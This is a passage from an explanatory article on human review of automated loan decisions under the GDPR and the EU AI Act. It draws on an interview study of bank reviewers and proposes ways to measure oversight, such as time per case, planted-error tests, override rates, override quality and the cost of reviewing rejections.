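Many reviewers did not understand what kind of system they were working with. Some users called it AI, while managers explained that it only followed rules. The mistake matters because a reviewer who knows that the rule is "no current income" knows what to ask the retiring couple, while one who imagines a sophisticated AI may assume that it has already taken the severance payment into account. HIIG warns that this uncertainty can lead staff either to accept recommendations uncritically or to question them too much. Training could correct this misunderstanding fairly cheaply.

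The bank's incentives affect how willing reviewers are to use what they know. A bonus for lending volume encourages more risk-taking than one for accurate forecasts. "Error culture", meaning what the bank treats as a mistake and how it responds, also matters, according to the study. If an analyst has to explain every default that follows an override, but never a wrongful rejection that followed the system's recommendation, agreeing with the system is safer for the analyst's career.

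Time is not one of the 14 factors, although Züger and colleagues mention workload, stress and fatigue as neglected influences in their review of earlier research. The omission is surprising because officers at the Chinese small-business lender made smaller improvements to the AI's loan terms during busy hours. An analyst with authority and good information but only three minutes per file doesn't have time to phone an applicant about a pension.

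The study is more useful as a checklist of factors than as a ranking of them, because the researchers did not observe decisions or compare the outcomes of cases with and without review. Their interviewees may also overrate human judgment, because many of them exercised it in their jobs. But the examples of missing income are specific enough to take seriously, and they show how a reviewer can correct a decision without being better than the system at predicting defaults.

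### Matching the duties to measurements

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a numerical standard for human review. A bank can still collect evidence on whether its reviewers are able to do what the law expects:

| Legal duty | What a bank can measure |
|---|---|
| The decision is not solely automated (GDPR, Article 22) | Time per case, and how far the recommendation moves the decision |
| The applicant can obtain human intervention and contest the decision (Article 22) | Time to a second decision, and the share of contested decisions that change |
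| Overseers understand the system and notice malfunctions (AI Act, Article 14) | Share of planted errors caught, and share of right recommendations wrongly rejected |
| Overseers are aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Share of planted errors accepted when the system appears certain and when it appears unsure |
| Overseers can disregard or reverse the output (Article 14) | Override rate and override quality |
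| Overseers have competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | Errors caught before and after training, caseload, and how often managers reverse an override |

Time per case is the easiest measure to record. A median of 20 seconds for a file that takes two minutes to read is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. A median of ten minutes is much weaker evidence of genuine review, because the analyst may be waiting for a page to load or reading closely without questioning anything. Logging whether the analyst opened the bank statements would help interpret the figure.

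A bank could test how strongly analysts' decisions depend on the recommendation by giving them copies of old applications and randomly showing a green or red light on each. Suppose they approve 85% of the files with a green light and 25% of comparable files with a red one. The light alone then accounts for a difference of 60 percentage points. This test measures the recommendation's influence directly, which a rate of agreement can't do. Some influence is reasonable if the system is usually right.

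A bank can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors in their queue. It can do this without affecting any real applicant by taking old cases and adding errors a careful reader could detect, such as a salary that doesn't match the payslip. The test also needs unaltered cases, because an analyst who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. The number of planted errors has to be fairly large. An analyst who catches 30 of 40 has a measured rate of 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. The test is therefore better suited to judging a team or a new screen than to ranking individual analysts.

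The override rate is of very little use without data on outcomes, although every bank can count it. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Analysts who override 5% of the recommendations could correct every mistake and raise accuracy from 95% to 100%. With the same override rate, they could instead reject 50 correct recommendations, leave every mistake in place and lower accuracy to 90%.

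A low override rate can come from an excellent system, from analysts who have stopped checking or from managers who discourage disagreement. If only five of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, more than ten overrides would be certain to reduce accuracy, so a regulator that required a rate of 5%, or 50 overrides, would make decisions less accurate. A high rate may mean that analysts are catching errors after a change in the economy, or that they distrust the system and prefer their own judgment. The microloan evaluators improved on their algorithm by overriding it selectively rather than often.

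The override rate can also leave out the most useful interventions. When a front-desk adviser corrects an income figure before the system runs, the application gets a green light instead of a red one, and nobody records an override. Applications that staff process manually from the start aren't counted either, unless the bank logs them separately.

Override quality is harder to measure but more informative. Suppose analysts approve 100 applicants to whom the system had given a red light and an average repayment chance of 70%. If 88 repay, the analysts probably had information that the system lacked. If 71 repay, the analysts only applied a looser standard, and the bank may have lost money. Repayment results take months or years, and overrides that turn an applicant down produce none. For a quicker but weaker check, a second analyst can judge a sample of those rejections without seeing the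 system's recommendation or the first analyst's decision.

### Does human review protect applicants?

The best argument for human review is that forms and rules can't anticipate every applicant's circumstances. The couple with the severance payment and the parents on leave were reasonable applicants with unusual paperwork, and only someone with the power to make an exception could help them. Review also gives applicants someone to persuade. A right to contest a decision does little for them if the lender only runs the same data through the same rules again. Züger and colleagues also cite evidence that people initially trust decisions more when a person is involved, although that trust would be misplaced if the person had no real influence.

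The opposing view is that reviewers add cost and make their own errors, while everyone else becomes less careful because a person is checking. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human looks it over. Züger and colleagues report that at one lender, an employee could reject an application that otherwise looked good because of a bad gut feeling. They also warn that a company may put someone in the process mainly to take the blame. In the American car-loan experiment, the automated system's loans were more profitable and defaulted less often than those of human underwriters.

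These positions conflict less than they seem to, because review is easier to justify when the reviewer can learn something missing from the file than when a second person merely rereads the same data. A bank that has someone sign off on every green and red light would bear most of the cost of review and gain little of the protection.

If 10,000 applicants a year get a red light and a proper review costs €15 each, reviewing them all costs €150,000. If the review leads to loans for 200 good applicants who each bring the bank €1,000 in profit, the bank gains €50,000. If it finds only 100, the bank loses €50,000, although the applicants may still value those loans far more than the bank does. To estimate how many good applicants it is rejecting, the bank could have risk analysts reassess a random 500 of the rejected applications without seeing the light, contact the applicants where something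 is unclear, and lend to those who pass. If ten of the 500 deserved a loan, roughly 200 of the 10,000 would too, and the bank should probably widen the yellow band or give applicants with unusual incomes an easier way to reach an analyst.
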